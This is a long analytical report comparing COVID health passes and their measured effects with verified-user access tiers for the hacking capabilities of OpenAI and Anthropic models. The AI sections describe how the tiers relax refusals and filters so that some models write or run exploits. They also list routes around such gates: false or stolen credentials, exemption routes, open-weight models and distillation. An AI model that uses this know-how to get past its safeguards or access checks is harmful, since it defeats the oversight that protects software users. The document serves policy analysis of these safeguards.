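# Verified-user access to dangerous AI capabilities compared with COVID health passes

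## Health passes and verified access to AI in outline

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments required people to show a health pass before entering certain places. A health pass, or COVID certificate, showed that its holder had received a vaccine, had recovered from the disease or had recently tested negative. Since early 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have similarly reserved their models' strongest hacking abilities for verified users, the people and organisations whose identity, and sometimes purpose, they have checked. Passing the check gives a user an access tier, which is a level of AI capability, or of reduced safeguards, that other users do not get. Safeguards are the trained refusals, automated filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do for a user.

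In both COVID health passes and verified access to AI, a gatekeeper uses a few facts about a stranger to estimate how dangerous that person is. There appears to be no detailed published comparison of the two schemes, so the parallels drawn here are inferences and need more checking than the facts about either one.

### What a health pass recorded and how a venue checked it

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/953* (2021) established the EU Digital COVID Certificate, which came in three types. A vaccination certificate gave the holder's identity, the vaccine, the number of doses and the issuer. A test certificate gave the type, date and result of a test. A recovery certificate recorded a past infection, and authorities could issue it no earlier than 11 days after the first positive test. People received a separate certificate for each event, free of charge, on paper or on a phone. The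 certificates expired, and the Council of the EU's *EU digital COVID certificate* lists validity periods of 270 days for a completed first course of vaccine and 180 days for recovery.

At the door, the holder showed a QR code and staff scanned it with an app. The code contained the certificate's data and a digital signature. Each hospital, test centre or health authority that issued certificates had its own signing key, according to the European Commission's *EU Digital COVID Certificate* (2021). The system used public-key cryptography, in which the issuer signs with a secret key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a forger changed even one digit of a date, the signature would no longer match. EU lawmakers insisted that the check work offline and without notifying the issuer, so that issuers would not learn where people used their certificates.

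A valid signature proved that a real issuer had certified someone, but not that the person holding the phone was the one certified. Staff who chose to check could compare the name and date of birth on the certificate with an identity card.

The EU's rules covered travel between countries, while national governments set the rules for restaurants, concerts and hairdressers. The University of Oxford's *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage* covers six countries that made passes a legal requirement between April and September 2021: Denmark, Israel, Italy, France, Germany and Switzerland. The EU format applied from 1 July 2021 until its legal basis lapsed on 30 June 2023, and the World Health Organization took over the system for global use that same month. According to the developers' site, ehn-dcc-development, EU and neighbouring European states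 alone issued more than 1.8 billion certificates.

Governments differed over which certificates they accepted for entry. The wider rule accepted any of the three, and Germans called it 3G, after their words for vaccinated, recovered and tested. The narrower 2G rule excluded test certificates. Because vaccination, recovery and testing each had a separate certificate, a government could switch between the rules without reissuing any.

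The narrower rule, which refuses tests, serves a rather different purpose from the wider one, which accepts them. A negative test is evidence about whether a person is infectious now, but it goes out of date within a day or two. It lets an unvaccinated person carry on as before, with some inconvenience. Vaccination lowers risk for longer but doesn't show whether a person is currently infectious. A rule that accepts tests therefore works mainly as a screen, while a rule that refuses them puts much more pressure on people to get vaccinated. The narrower rule may also admit a vaccinated person who has recently been infected and turn away an unvaccinated person who has no infection.

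The legal case for COVID health passes depended on an assumption about transmission. EU lawmakers wrote that vaccinated, recovered and recently tested people "seem to have a reduced risk of infecting people". The tentative wording was appropriate because the evidence was still coming in.

### Why one AI skill serves both sides

The AI gates so far mostly concern cybersecurity, where it is hard to separate defensive from offensive use. Finding flaws in software is the clearest example. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, read its data or take it over. To find one, a person or a model reads the code, spots a suspicious step, and then usually writes an exploit, a small program that proves the mistake matters. Defenders and attackers both do this work. The defender then repairs the code, while the attacker runs the exploit against machines that haven't been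 repaired.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company told the maintainers, who fixed the flaw. An attacker could have used the same finding to knock firewalls offline.

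An AI developer can infer little about a user's intent from the request alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer checking their own code or from a thief who has copied someone else's. Safeguards strict enough to stop the thief will also stop the programmer. Anthropic accepts this tradeoff on its general models, whose safeguards "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

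If a company refuses everyone, defenders who obey its terms lose the tool altogether, while criminals can turn to another model or to the skills they already had. So the developers ask about the user as well as the request.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses vary with a user's level of access, using a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit with documentation, the default GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or offered harmless substitutes such as a version scanner. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified defender but declined to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI gave to fewer partners, did run it.

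An access tier can relax the filters around a model, the model's own trained tendency to refuse, or both. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reports a test made of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters relaxed for verified users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Relaxing the filters alone therefore made almost no difference on these requests. OpenAI wrote the test itself and filled it with high-risk requests, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday defensive work, where relaxing the filters probably helps a good deal more.

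### How the AI tiers came about

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would try a trusted-access programme. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking contests, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened as a pilot on 5 February 2026.

OpenAI gave several reasons for basing access on trust. Requests could be ambiguous, and earlier restrictions had hindered people working in good faith. The company also expected other providers to release many capable models soon, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. It reasoned that if attackers were going to have such tools anyway, defenders should have them first.

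Anthropic began much more narrowly. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Later that month OpenAI argued against limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners". It did not name Anthropic, but the description fits. Its plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), proposes tiers of access, with stricter vetting, monitoring and security requirements for more powerful capabilities. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities would get help through intermediaries, because many could not operate the models themselves. OpenAI sells this access, so its case for wide distribution warrants some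 caution.

The two companies' access schemes have since become more similar. OpenAI introduced its Daybreak initiative in May 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026) and set up two tiers under that name in August. Daybreak Blue offers general models with relaxed filters, and Daybreak Red offers the specially trained ones. OpenAI released the newest of these, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on 5 November. Anthropic widened Glasswing from about 50 to about 200 organisations in June, and on 6 October it moved to three tiers under its Cyber Verification Program. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier with a photo ID, but the upper two are only for organisations.

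### Three aims that a gate may have

People who argue about whether a gate works often have different jobs in mind for it.

The most obvious aim of both health passes and verified access to AI is to keep risky people out. Turning away one infectious diner can also protect people who were never in the restaurant, because each infection can lead to more. Epidemiologists describe this spread by the reproduction number (R), the average number of people whom one infected person infects. At an R of 2, one case leads to two more, then four, then eight; below 1, the outbreak shrinks. Immunity lowers R, and critical coverage is the immune share of a population above which R falls below 1. An access tier keeps out people who would use a model to break into other people's systems, unless they manage to pass the check.

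Restricting access can also induce people to become safer. The Oxford researchers describe this as a second purpose of health passes. Unvaccinated people might get a vaccine in order to go to a concert, and uptake did rise in some of the countries studied. A vaccinated person carries less risk for a while wherever they go, not only at the concert. AI developers also set conditions for access. OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires multi-factor authentication even for organisations in its lowest tier. Unlike vaccination, which makes the person safer, these measures make an account harder to steal but don't change its owner's intentions.

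The remaining aim is to get protection to defenders first, and it explains much of what the developers have done. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. If so, restricting access gives defenders time to make repairs before then. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* serves the same aim by offering $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to hospitals and similar organisations. Health passes did very little to get protection to particular groups first. The closer parallel in the pandemic is the vaccine queue, which gave priority to care-home residents and medical staff.

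A gate may do well on one aim and badly on another. If equally capable models will be widely available within a year, an access tier cannot keep the capability from attackers for long, but it could still give defenders a useful head start. The value of that head start depends on how much software gets repaired in time. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

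Judging any of these aims requires some notion of coverage, the share of whatever must be protected that a scheme reaches. That share depends on what is counted. A pass rule can cover nearly all adults and still miss most of the contacts through which a virus spreads, because nobody checks passes in private homes. In June, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so its 200 partners were about one defender in a thousand at best. But it had picked partners whose code many others rely on, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Coverage was therefore far higher as a share of the people who depend on the software. As a share of AI models, coverage is limited because a developer's access checks apply only to its own models.

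### The questions to answer, in order

Anyone designing or evaluating an access tier can work through the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. Which of the three aims does the gate serve, and what result would count as failure? A head start needs a date by which it will have done its work.
2. How does the harm spread, and what must the scheme cover: people, contacts, models or defenders? A threshold borrowed from epidemics is useful only if misuse spreads in something like the way infections do.
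3. What does the check prove about a user, and which honest users does it refuse? A passport proves a name, and a good deal less about a purpose.
4. How hard is it to get a false credential, meaning a pass or account that is forged, bought, borrowed or stolen, so that its user is not the person checked?
5. Which exemption routes exist? These are permitted ways in that skip the main check or the safeguards behind it.
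6. What can a refused person do instead? Displacement is the move of blocked activity to a place or model without the check. An open-weight model is one such destination. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, can create more of them.
7. What would have happened without the gate, and who is in a position to measure the difference?

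## What COVID certificates did to vaccination and infection

A health pass could reduce infections by getting more people vaccinated or by keeping infectious people out of the venues that checked it. Governments counted vaccine doses every day, so researchers can estimate the effect on vaccination fairly well. Hardly anyone recorded where people caught the virus, and much of the research on the effect of keeping infectious people out relies on models.

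To measure a pass's effect on vaccination or infection, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same country without the pass. No government assigned passes at random, and many introduced them when cases were rising or vaccination was slowing. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore mix the pass's effect with the effects of everything else happening at the time.

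### Estimating the extra vaccinations

In *The impact of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake*, the Oxford researchers Mills and Rüttenauer used synthetic control to compare six countries that had passes with a pool of countries they classed as having none (20 in this preprint, 19 in the published version). For each pass country, they weighted the countries in the pool so that their average resembled it before the pass in vaccination rate, case numbers, restrictions, age and wealth. The weighted average for France, for example, represented a France that never introduced a pass. They then added up the daily difference in doses between each pass country and its weighted average, from 20 days before the pass took effect to 40 days after. They started counting before the pass took effect because people rush to get vaccinated once they hear that one is coming.

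In the published version of its study, Oxford's Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science reports 127,823 extra doses per million people in France, 66,382 in Italy, 64,952 in Switzerland and 243,151 in Israel. It found no significant increase in Germany or Denmark. Denmark introduced its pass in April 2021, when vaccine was still scarce, mainly to encourage testing.

These estimates are less reliable than they look. The preprint estimated the French gain at about 37,000 doses per million over the same 60 days, less than a third of the published estimate. One possible reason is that the preprint matched France to its stand-in on vaccination rates 8 to 28 days before the pass took effect. President Macron had announced the pass by then and people had begun rushing to get vaccinated, so the match would hide part of the effect. The Israeli figure includes all doses, and Israel began offering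 boosters at almost the same time as it brought back its pass, so boosters may explain part of the increase. Mills and Rüttenauer also found a rise in Israeli first doses, but a smaller one.

The most persuasive evidence in the Oxford study is the ages of the people who responded. In July 2021 Switzerland required passes only for nightclubs and events with more than 1,000 people, and vaccination rose noticeably only among people under 20. In September it extended the rule to restaurants and leisure venues, and uptake then rose among people up to the age of 49. General fear of the virus would probably not have produced a pattern that matched the rules so closely. Switzerland opened vaccination to teenagers in stages, which could explain part of the July rise, though Mills and Rüttenauer thought this unlikely.

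Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, took a different approach. They borrowed a model that social scientists use to describe how new products and ideas spread. A few people adopt early, others copy them, and growth slows as the supply of willing people runs out. If x is the share of the population with at least one dose, its daily growth is

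x′ = (1 − x/K)(p + qx)

Here p is the rate at which people decide on their own to get vaccinated, q measures how strongly they follow others, and K is the share who would ever get vaccinated. The researchers fitted these parameters to data from the 100 days before each country announced its pass, then projected the curve to the end of 2021.

In France, 53.8% of the population had received a first dose on the day the pass was announced, and 78.2% had by the end of the year. Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that the figure would have reached 65.2% without the pass, and they attribute the difference of 13.0 percentage points to it. The same calculation gives 6.2 points for Germany and 9.7 for Italy.

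The estimated effect of the pass depends almost entirely on the ceiling. For France, the fitted ceiling was 65.8%, so the model predicted that uptake would have stopped there without the pass. Any later uptake above that level counts as an effect of the pass, even if the cause was fear of the Delta variant or a change in who could get a vaccine. France opened vaccination to children aged 12 and over only four weeks before the announcement, so the curve was fitted with little data on them.

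The results for people over 60 are more reliable, because they had been eligible for months and their uptake had already levelled off. In this group, passes raised uptake by an estimated 8.9 points in France and 4.4 in Italy. The researchers also ran their own synthetic control with 14 countries. Its estimates stayed within the diffusion model's margin of error until late September, when too few countries without passes remained for a comparison.

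Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and Woloszko grew more careful about causality over time. In the January 2022 working paper, they wrote that the announcements "led to increased vaccine uptake". The journal article reports an association and adds that the analysis cannot directly establish causation. The researchers also began as advocates of passes and, in *COVID certificates*, a plain-language account of the work, they describe urging the French government to adopt them, partly as an incentive to vaccinate.

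A third team, Karaivanov, Kim, Lu and Shigeoka, used the fact that Canadian provinces announced their passes on different dates, between early August and late September 2021. Provinces that had not yet announced a pass served as controls for those that had. The University of Tokyo's *The mandate effect* (2022) quotes Shigeoka as surprised by how much the announcement alone raised vaccination. *Public attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccine mandates and vaccine certificates in Canada* cites modelled gains ranging from about 4.4 percentage points in British Columbia to 8.2 in Alberta. The European countries did not have staggered announcements of this kind, so Karaivanov and colleagues extended each country's own earlier trend as the comparison.

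| | Mills and Rüttenauer: extra doses per 100 people, to 40 days after the start | Karaivanov and colleagues: percentage points, to 31 October 2021 | Oliu-Barton and colleagues: percentage points, to the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12.8 (8.8 to 18.8) | 8 | 13.0 (9.7 to 14.9) |
| Germany | 2.5 (−4.3 to 6.7) | 4.7 | 6.2 (2.6 to 6.9) |
| Italy | 6.6 (2.6 to 12.7) | 12.1 | 9.7 (5.4 to 12.3) |

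*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. All figures are as Oliu-Barton and colleagues report them.*

The French figures in the outer columns are nearly identical partly by coincidence. Oliu-Barton and colleagues present the Oxford result as 12.8 percentage points of the population, but the Oxford study counted doses, and 127,823 doses per million people is 12.8 doses per 100 people. Some of those doses went to people who had already had their first, so the Oxford estimate implies that the pass led less than 12.8% of the population to start vaccination.

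### Why the studies disagree about Germany

Most of the disagreement comes from the studies' different end dates. Germany's pass took effect on 23 August 2021, so the Oxford study's window closed at the start of October. Oliu-Barton and colleagues also found no significant effect in Germany by then. Their estimate became significant only at the end of November, when Germany extended the requirement to workplaces. The two studies are compatible if the restaurant rule did little and the workplace rule did more. German intensive care units were also under heavy pressure that autumn, which could have frightened people into getting vaccinated even without a pass.

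The Oxford study's choice of controls may have lowered its estimates as well. Oliu-Barton and colleagues list 12 of the preprint's 20 control countries, including Austria, Spain and the United States, as having announced their own passes before 22 September 2021. Some of those schemes were local or came late, but using controls that adopt passes makes the effect of passes look smaller. The problem would be worst in the estimates for countries that started late, such as Germany and Switzerland.

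Karaivanov and colleagues' estimate for Germany is harder to reconcile with the others. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a literature review, lists it as 4.7 points, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 5.1, 11 weeks after the announcement. At that point, in late October, the effect that Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated for Germany was still indistinguishable from zero. The narrow interval probably reflects how well a trend line fitted the earlier data. It doesn't account for the risk that the trend would have changed even without certificates.

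The Oxford researchers point to Germany's already high coverage to explain why it gained less. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the day each country announced its scheme, Italy had given first doses to 61.6% of its population and Germany to 62.5%. The design of the German scheme looks like a better explanation. Federal states could exempt districts with few infections, and the rules varied from place to place. Both leading candidates in that autumn's federal election also publicly opposed passes. France and Italy each announced a single national rule backed by the central government.

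### Where passes did not raise vaccination

In the United States, cities introduced the rules, which required proof of vaccination to enter restaurants, gyms and theatres. Melo, Neilson and Kemboi (2023), in *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes*, studied nine of these cities, including New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. They compared each city's metropolitan area with a weighted average of 812 areas that had no such rule, and found no significant effect on first doses, cases or deaths in any of the nine. The journal version, published under the same title in November 2025, reports similar results.

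Melo and colleagues suggest that an unvaccinated New Yorker could eat in the next town, which a Parisian could not do. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and there are other explanations. Their data cover whole metropolitan areas, including suburbs, which would dilute any effect inside the city limits. Four of the nine cities didn't announce their rules until December 2021, when many of the people open to persuasion already had a first dose. Weekly vaccination figures also varied widely, so a modest effect would be easy to miss when comparing one treated area at a time. The study is good evidence that the rules in American cities didn't have an effect as large as France's, but weaker evidence that they had no effect at all.

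Elsewhere, studies fairly consistently link passes to higher vaccination. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* reports that daily doses rose in all eight countries it covers after passes began, immediately in Spain and gradually in Greece. In the literature review, 12 of 16 studies linked passes to higher uptake, but that count somewhat overstates the evidence because some of the 12 measured only what people said they would do.

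### From extra doses to deaths averted

Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimate that passes averted 3,979 deaths in France, 1,133 in Germany and 1,331 in Italy by the end of 2021. The interval for Germany runs from −312 to 1,358, so it includes zero. They estimate that without passes, France would have had 32% more deaths over the period and Italy 14% more.

The researchers estimated these deaths by combining their estimate of the extra vaccinations with the protection that vaccines gave against severe disease, which they set at 81% after one dose and 92% after two. They used separate figures for older people in France and Italy. The separate figures matter because passes raised vaccination most among young people, who were the least likely to die.

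The second step is much safer than the first. Many medical studies had established that vaccines prevented severe illness from Delta, so if the pass did lead to extra vaccinations, it almost certainly averted some deaths. If the true French gain was nearer to the 8 points of Karaivanov and colleagues than to 13, the pass averted correspondingly fewer deaths. The calculation leaves out any reduction in spread from vaccinated people, which would make the estimate too low. It also leaves out any extra spread from people using their passes to enter places such as nightclubs.

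At the end of 2021, France had 52.4 COVID patients in intensive care per million people. The researchers estimate that without the pass it would have had 76.1, more than the 74.8 at which it had entered its third lockdown.

### Did checked venues spread less infection?

A pass's effect on infections depends on what the venue would have done without it. A pass reduces the number of risky guests in a restaurant that would otherwise have been full with no checks, but it adds contacts if the restaurant would otherwise have been closed. French nightclubs had been shut for more than a year when Oliu-Barton and colleagues proposed using passes to reopen them, and reopening them is very unlikely to have reduced infections compared with keeping them closed.

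The Oxford researchers looked at reported cases as a secondary question. Relative to the control countries, cases fell after passes began in France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland and rose in Israel and Denmark. They concluded that the effect was hard to assess, which seems right. A government that acts near the peak of a wave will see cases fall soon afterwards regardless. A pass that prompts people to get tested, as in Denmark, will also uncover infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

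The four nations of the United Kingdom offer a better comparison, because they introduced passes at different times in late 2021, with England last. *The impact of COVID-19 certification mandates on the number of cases* (López-Güell, Prats-Uribe and colleagues, 2023) used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in, say, Wales after its pass began and subtracts the change in England over the same days. This works if the two nations would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

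Northern Ireland had the clearest result. Its pass, which began on 29 November, covered pubs and restaurants as well as big events, and cases afterwards were about 10 per 100,000 people lower than the English trend implied. Wales began requiring passes at nightclubs and large events in October, with no detectable effect on cases. When it added cinemas, theatres and concert halls in November, cases fell by nearly 8 per 100,000 relative to England. Hospital admissions also fell in both places.

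In Scotland, cases rose relative to England. López-Güell and colleagues discount this result because Scottish and English cases were already on different paths before the pass began. They describe Scotland's fall in hospital admissions as significant, but their interval runs from −0.219 to 0.024 per 100,000, which includes zero. England introduced its pass on 15 December, when Omicron was already dominant, and cases and admissions kept rising.

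López-Güell and colleagues conclude that passes reduced transmission while Delta was the main variant. Their results suggest this but don't prove it. The first Welsh pass seemed to reduce hospital admissions without reducing cases, which is odd for a measure meant to prevent infections. The comparison for Northern Ireland also coincides with the start of Omicron's rapid spread in England. If Omicron reached Northern Ireland a little later, England's surge would have made the Northern Irish pass look effective.

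Other measured results are mixed. Melo and colleagues found no effect on cases or deaths in American cities. NBER's *College Vaccine Mandates Reduced Local COVID Infections and Deaths* reports 10% fewer cases over a semester, and 13% fewer deaths, in the counties surrounding American colleges that required vaccination. But a college could apply its vaccination requirement to everyone on campus for months, which is a much stronger measure than checking people at a restaurant door. And 95% of the colleges with vaccine mandates also required masks indoors.

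### What the Dutch models add

The most detailed work on infection came from the Netherlands, where the health ministry commissioned a report from researchers at TU Delft, UMC Utrecht and the firm Populytics. *Effectiviteit van verschillende toepassingen van het Coronatoegangsbewijs* (2022) models how different entry rules would change the reproduction number, R. The researchers considered 3G (vaccinated, recovered or tested), 2G (vaccinated or recovered) and a rule they called 1G, under which everybody needs a recent negative test, vaccinated or not.

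For mid-November 2021, when Delta was dominant, they assumed that people had half their normal number of contacts. They then calculated how low R had to be for the country to reopen fully without R rising above 1, if every place except homes and schools checked passes. R could start as high as 0.9 with 1G, 0.85 with 2G and 0.8 with 3G. So under Delta, a pass could allow a good deal more social life when the epidemic was already shrinking.

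By January 2022 Omicron had pushed R to about 1.8. In the best case, the same broad use of 2G would have reduced R by 16.0%, and 3G by 15.3%. If workplaces didn't check, the reductions would have been 9.8% and 5.4%. All of these would have left R well above 1. Universal testing would have reduced R by 44.9% in the best case, which was still not enough to bring it below 1.

The rules lost effect because a 2G or 3G pass is useful only if the people it admits are less likely to be infectious than the people it turns away. Suppose that 100 people want to enter a bar, 15 of them unvaccinated, and that 2% of the unvaccinated are infectious. If vaccination reduces that risk by three quarters, turning away the 15 removes about 40% of the infectious guests. If vaccination reduces it by only a fifth, turning them away removes about 18%. Omicron got past vaccine protection much more easily than Delta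 had, immunity was fading anyway, and many unvaccinated people had by then gained some protection from having had the disease. Vaccination certificates stayed valid but became a poorer guide to who was likely to be infectious. Testing everyone for infection avoids most of this problem, because a test doesn't depend on who has immunity.

Testing everyone screens best, but it removes the reward for getting vaccinated. The 2G rule keeps that reward, but according to the Dutch figures it screened barely better than 3G when most venues took part.

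The best-case figures also assume that people who are refused entry stay at home. TU Delft's *Effectiveness of 2G and 3G has declined* (2022) summarises a survey of 3,079 people, 783 of them unvaccinated. Between 300,000 and 325,000 unvaccinated adults were using negative tests to get into venues in November 2021. If 2G had shut them out, about 40% would have met people from outside their household somewhere else, for example at home instead of in a bar. The report estimates that 180,000 to 195,000 would definitely have had fewer contacts. That is roughly 1% of the population, which seems too few to change the course of an epidemic.

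These results come from a model, not from measurements of what Dutch passes did. According to TU Delft's English summary, the 3G pass "helped to bring the reproduction number below 1.0" in November 2021. The Dutch report says only that a pass could bring it below 1 in the model. Infections and hospital admissions rose sharply that November while 3G was in force, although they might have risen faster without it. The researchers trust the differences between rules more than the exact numbers, and they wanted better data on how many contacts people have in each kind of venue.

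Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, had already asked whether an earlier TU Delft calculation, based on one fictitious event with 100,000 visitors, was solid enough to support policy. The minister replied that it was a worked example of what passes could do. In another answer, he acknowledged that the model had underestimated one of its probabilities. After the January 2022 report, the Dutch Ministry of Health accepted in *Toelichting ACC-19* (2022) that passes had limited effect under Omicron, but wanted to keep them available in case conditions changed.

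### Trust and hardened refusal

Kevin Bardosh and colleagues argued in 2022 that passes reduced public trust and made people who were already reluctant more determined to refuse vaccination. If so, passes could increase first doses but reduce later cooperation, and a study that stops after 40 days or at the end of the year would miss that reduction.

The Dutch survey gives this worry some support. More unvaccinated people said they would get vaccinated if the government abolished the pass than if it tightened the rules, though most were certain they would never get a vaccine. Many vaccinated people had doubts about a booster, especially those who had waited months after their invitation to get their first dose. The pass had probably pushed many of these latecomers to get vaccinated, but the survey doesn't establish that it caused their doubts.

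Canadian research contains similar hints. In *Identifying barriers and facilitators to COVID-19 vaccination uptake*, a study of people who use drugs, 19 of 50 vaccinated participants said they had felt forced. *COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Vaccine Hesitancy among Black People in Canada* raises the possibility that mandates added to hesitancy in a group they disproportionately affected. Neither paper shows how often pressure backfired across the population.

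Mills and Rüttenauer responded to earlier surveys of this kind by arguing that researchers should look at what people do as well as what they say they intend to do. France had some of the highest vaccine hesitancy in Europe, yet large numbers of people got vaccinated after the government announced the pass. People who dislike passes also have a reason to tell pollsters that passes make them less willing to get vaccinated, as a form of protest. In an American survey in the literature review, the prospect of certificates made people who didn't want one neither detectably more nor detectably less willing to get vaccinated.

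The reply is a good answer to the claim that passes reduced first doses overall, but a weak answer to the claim about trust, because a person can get vaccinated and still resent it. Testing the claim about trust would require following the same people for years, through boosters and other vaccines, and comparing them with similar people who never faced a pass.

### How strong the evidence is for each effect

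**The evidence that certificates increased vaccination is strong for national schemes and weak for local ones.** Three teams using different methods found substantial gains in France and Italy, and the Swiss age pattern is hard to explain without the pass. The size of the gains is much less certain. A range of 5 to 13 percentage points seems fair for France and Italy, with a smaller and slower gain in Germany and no demonstrated gain in American cities.

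**The evidence that certificates reduced deaths is moderate.** They very likely prevented some deaths in France and Italy, because they increased vaccination there. The figure of around 6,500 deaths prevented across France, Italy and Germany is an estimate with a wide margin of error, and the German part could be zero.

**Checking passes at venues may have modestly reduced infections under Delta, but the effect was too small to stop the spread under Omicron.** The British results and the Dutch models both suggest a benefit under Delta, but neither can separate it cleanly from other causes. This is the weakest part of the case for passes, and also the part that most resembles an AI access check. The best-supported benefit of passes came from people getting vaccinated to obtain one, and an identity check on an AI user has no equivalent of the vaccine. The success of passes in raising vaccination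 is therefore a poor reason to expect AI checks to work. This is an inference from comparing the two schemes, and no study has tested it.

Some people clearly felt coerced by COVID passes, and some said the pressure made them less willing to get vaccinated. It remains unknown whether passes did lasting damage to trust, and whether any damage outweighed the gain in first doses.

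## The epidemic coverage threshold and what carries over to AI misuse

During an epidemic, even a small effect on infections can be worth having, because when R is just above 1, a slight reduction turns a growing outbreak into a shrinking one. Health planners can therefore aim for critical coverage, the level at which the outbreak shrinks even though some people remain unprotected. Most kinds of AI misuse have no comparable level at which checking most users, or gating most models, would be enough.

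### How much immunity stops an outbreak

Let R0 be the reproduction number in a population with no immunity. Suppose that a share c of people have had a vaccine, and that the vaccine prevents a share e of the transmission that would otherwise pass through them. Vaccination then prevents a share ce of all infections, and the reproduction number falls to

R = R0(1 − ce)

Setting R to 1 and solving for c gives the critical coverage:

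c* = (1 − 1/R0)/e

To end an outbreak with an R0 of 3, vaccination has to prevent two in three infections, or 67%. If the vaccine is 90% effective, 74% of people need to be vaccinated. With an R0 of 6, vaccination has to prevent five in six infections. If the vaccine is only 60% effective, the required coverage is 139%, which is impossible, so vaccination couldn't end the outbreak. It would still slow the spread and protect people from severe illness.

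*Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission*, a study of people who inject drugs in 16 American states, uses the same formula and assumes that people mix at random. As R0 increases, the share of a population that must be immune rises quickly and then levels off. According to *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target*, this share is 75% at an R0 of 4, 90% at 10 and 95% at 20. *A Mathematical Model of COVID-19 with Vaccination and Treatment* uses a more detailed model and also finds that a disease can persist at high coverage if the vaccine is weak and R0 is far above 1.

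Above the threshold, unvaccinated people are also safer, because chains of infection that would have reached them end earlier, at someone who is immune.

### Adding a pass to the calculation

A pass reduces risky contacts in some places and leaves the rest of life alone. Suppose that a share v of all transmission happens in venues that check passes, and that checking cuts transmission there by a share k. The reproduction number becomes

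R(1 − vk)

With v = 0.3 and k = 0.5, the pass removes 15% of transmission. An R of 1.1 falls to 0.94, and the outbreak shrinks. An R of 1.5 falls only to 1.28, so the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly. A pass can make a growing outbreak shrink only if R starts below 1/(1 − vk), which is about 1.18 in this example. In a briefing note, VWS, the Dutch health ministry, similarly suggested that passes might reverse exponential growth when R was just above 1.

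Those inputs are generous. *Covid passports will only reduce transmission by five percent, report claims* (Reilly) describes a leaked British government assessment of a planned scheme. The assessment estimated that only 2–13% of transmission happened in the venues the scheme would cover, and that passes would cut transmission there by 40–45%. Overall transmission would have fallen by 1–5%, enough to make an outbreak shrink only if R was below about 1.05.

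Dutch estimates of k vary a good deal. *OMT 130 Effectiviteit CTB*, a note from the national public health institute (RIVM), estimated that ending the 3G rule would raise infections at checked venues by about 59%. That implies the rule was preventing about 37% of the infections that would otherwise have occurred there. *Effectiviteit van verschillende toepassingen van het Coronatoegangsbewijs*, a study by a Delft-led team, calculated that even the stricter 2G rule would prevent only 15% of infections among visitors in November 2021. k also depends heavily on how well the vaccine works. The study's 2G figure rose to 37% if vaccines protected as well as they were expected to after boosters, and fell to 7% if protection was poor. The team assumed that infection was equally common among people with and without immunity, and warned that this understated the effect of 2G.

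People who can't get in may also meet elsewhere. If 40% of the transmission that the pass prevented in the example above reappeared in private homes, an R of 1.1 would fall only to 1.001, and the outbreak would not shrink. The Delft-led team assumed in its model that 30% of the people 2G shut out of leisure venues and shops would meet each other instead. A related worry in the British assessment was that passes would push people out of large venues and into badly ventilated pubs.

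The value of v is not fixed either. The Dutch report describes a French study that compared infected people with uninfected ones in the summer of 2021. Infections were associated mostly with bars and private gatherings early that summer, and most strongly with nightclubs after they reopened to pass holders on 9 July.

### What the pass models found

*Risk assessment of COVID-19 epidemic resurgence in relation to SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Krueger, Gogolewski and colleagues, 2022) models a pass that relaxes restrictions for its holders. Restrictions are measured on a scale from 0 (normal life) to 1 (no transmission). Contacts among pass holders could have a lower level of restrictions, while all other contacts, including those between holders and non-holders, stayed at the higher level.

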